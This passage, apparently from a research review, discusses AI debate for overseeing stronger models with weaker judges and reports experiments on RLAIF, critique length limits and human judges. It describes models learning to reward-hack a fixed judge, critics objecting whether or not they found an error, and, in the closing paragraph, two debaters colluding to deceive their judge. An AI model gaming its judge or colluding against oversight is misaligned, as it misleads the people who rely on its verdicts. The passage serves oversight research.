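Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell whether one would be enough. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they add a mathematics task and describe the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. This fits the coding results, where debate helped only the judge that could solve the most problems. But debate also helped judges that could solve only 13% and 29% of the puzzles alone, so the minimum can't be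 a fixed share of problems solved.

A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. In the three successful pairs, removing the later rounds left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap on the coding problems, which suggests judges needed an independent check more than additional argument.

### Training arguers against a weak judge

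The models in these experiments argued as well as they could, but they had not practised on the judge. A model trained with rewards for convincing a particular judge can learn that judge's weaknesses. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. AI judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates about long texts, but not when a lone consultant was trained to be persuasive.

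*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable model and harder problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts replace the human ratings used in RLHF. "Reward hacking" means earning rewards without doing the task properly.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

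In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate training, a critic wrote an objection for the judge to read before voting, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model learned to write both solutions and objections. A third version rewarded the model according to the answer key, to show how well it could do with perfect supervision.

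| What the reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who read only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| A judge who also read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy held steady |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on the answer key, but the gain was only two percentage points and came from four debate runs and three ordinary ones. The more important difference is that in ordinary RLAIF, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall, so anyone who saw only its verdicts would have thought the model was still improving. Developers use AI judges mainly for tasks without an answer key, where they couldn't tell when to stop training.

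A further experiment suggests why learning to fool a judge can be easier than learning mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was smaller for the model trained to satisfy the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that each problem may need its own mathematics, while a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one problem to the next. Learning to fool the judge on a few problems could therefore change how the model answers many others.

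The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the model learned to hack it sooner. Letting the model answer the critic made up for much of this, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the additional round, as Elasky and colleagues also found.

### Word limits and what they cost

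Debate training worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers limit what the players can do, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking, in which a player learns to win approval by means other than being right.

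Penalties for critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this takeover, and training went about equally well with all three limits. The solution had no such limit. However, a critic may not have enough room to explain a subtle mistake, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. This is a concern because long arguments with one hidden error are among the hardest cases for debate. Experiments on competition problems may not reveal how serious the problem is.

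The limits kept the game balanced but didn't make the critic honest. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both behaved in the same adversarial way because the reward was the same. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider this a failure in itself. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the model's ability to write solutions, and they want those solutions to survive the toughest possible attack.

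That is a reasonable defence of the training method, but the people auditing the results would be reading critiques from a model that had learned to object whether or not it had found a mistake. If they couldn't solve the problem themselves, they might be no better than the judge at telling which objections were valid.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to be both honest and convincing. They trained it with the answer key, rewarding it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although in a separate test the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

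Two simpler remedies did worse than ordinary RLAIF. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the model set out its solution in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) found a similar benefit from critics, using a substitute for training that takes less compute. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate many solutions to each problem and selected the ones a weaker judge rated highest. On hard coding problems, stronger selection raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the most effective critiques had no clear additional effect. The main tests used only 28 problems. A rebuttal round helped on code and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

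### How far the results apply to people

Approval and accuracy probably diverge with human judges too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's flaws unless something counteracts this. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people checking a model's answers accepted more wrong ones after the model was trained with RLHF, though faults in that training make the result weaker evidence than it first appeared.

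Human judges can adapt, however. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments grew warier of a chatbot that had misled them, but only if they learned the right answers. Developers lose that advantage if they train a model to imitate people's ratings and then use that model as the judge.

Limits on length might help people too. Long messages contributed a lot to an AI's persuasiveness in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments they contributed a lot to people's confidence. But nobody in either study judged a debate, so the best limit for a human judge could be very different from 150 words.

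Researchers could test whether the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified are met when the judges are people. An AI critic that greatly surpasses its judge should meet the first condition easily. It is less certain that people would check what the critic told them, because experts in an earlier study rarely checked an AI system's citations. A short trial on problems with known answers could measure both before anyone relied on a debate.

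The percentages don't apply directly to people. People have no Chatbot Arena ratings, so they can't be placed on Engels and colleagues' curves. A model judge's failure also doesn't imply that people would fail. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate improved human accuracy but gave most weaker models no comparable gain. The DeepMind judge and arguer also had similar designs and training, so the judge may have followed the arguments in ways that a person couldn't, or shared mistakes that a person would have caught.

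All the training runs at DeepMind used mathematics problems with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no such answer. Debate also depends on both models trying to win. Two models already inclined to deceive their judge could cooperate instead, and the judge would no longer hear the objections that were supposed to protect it.
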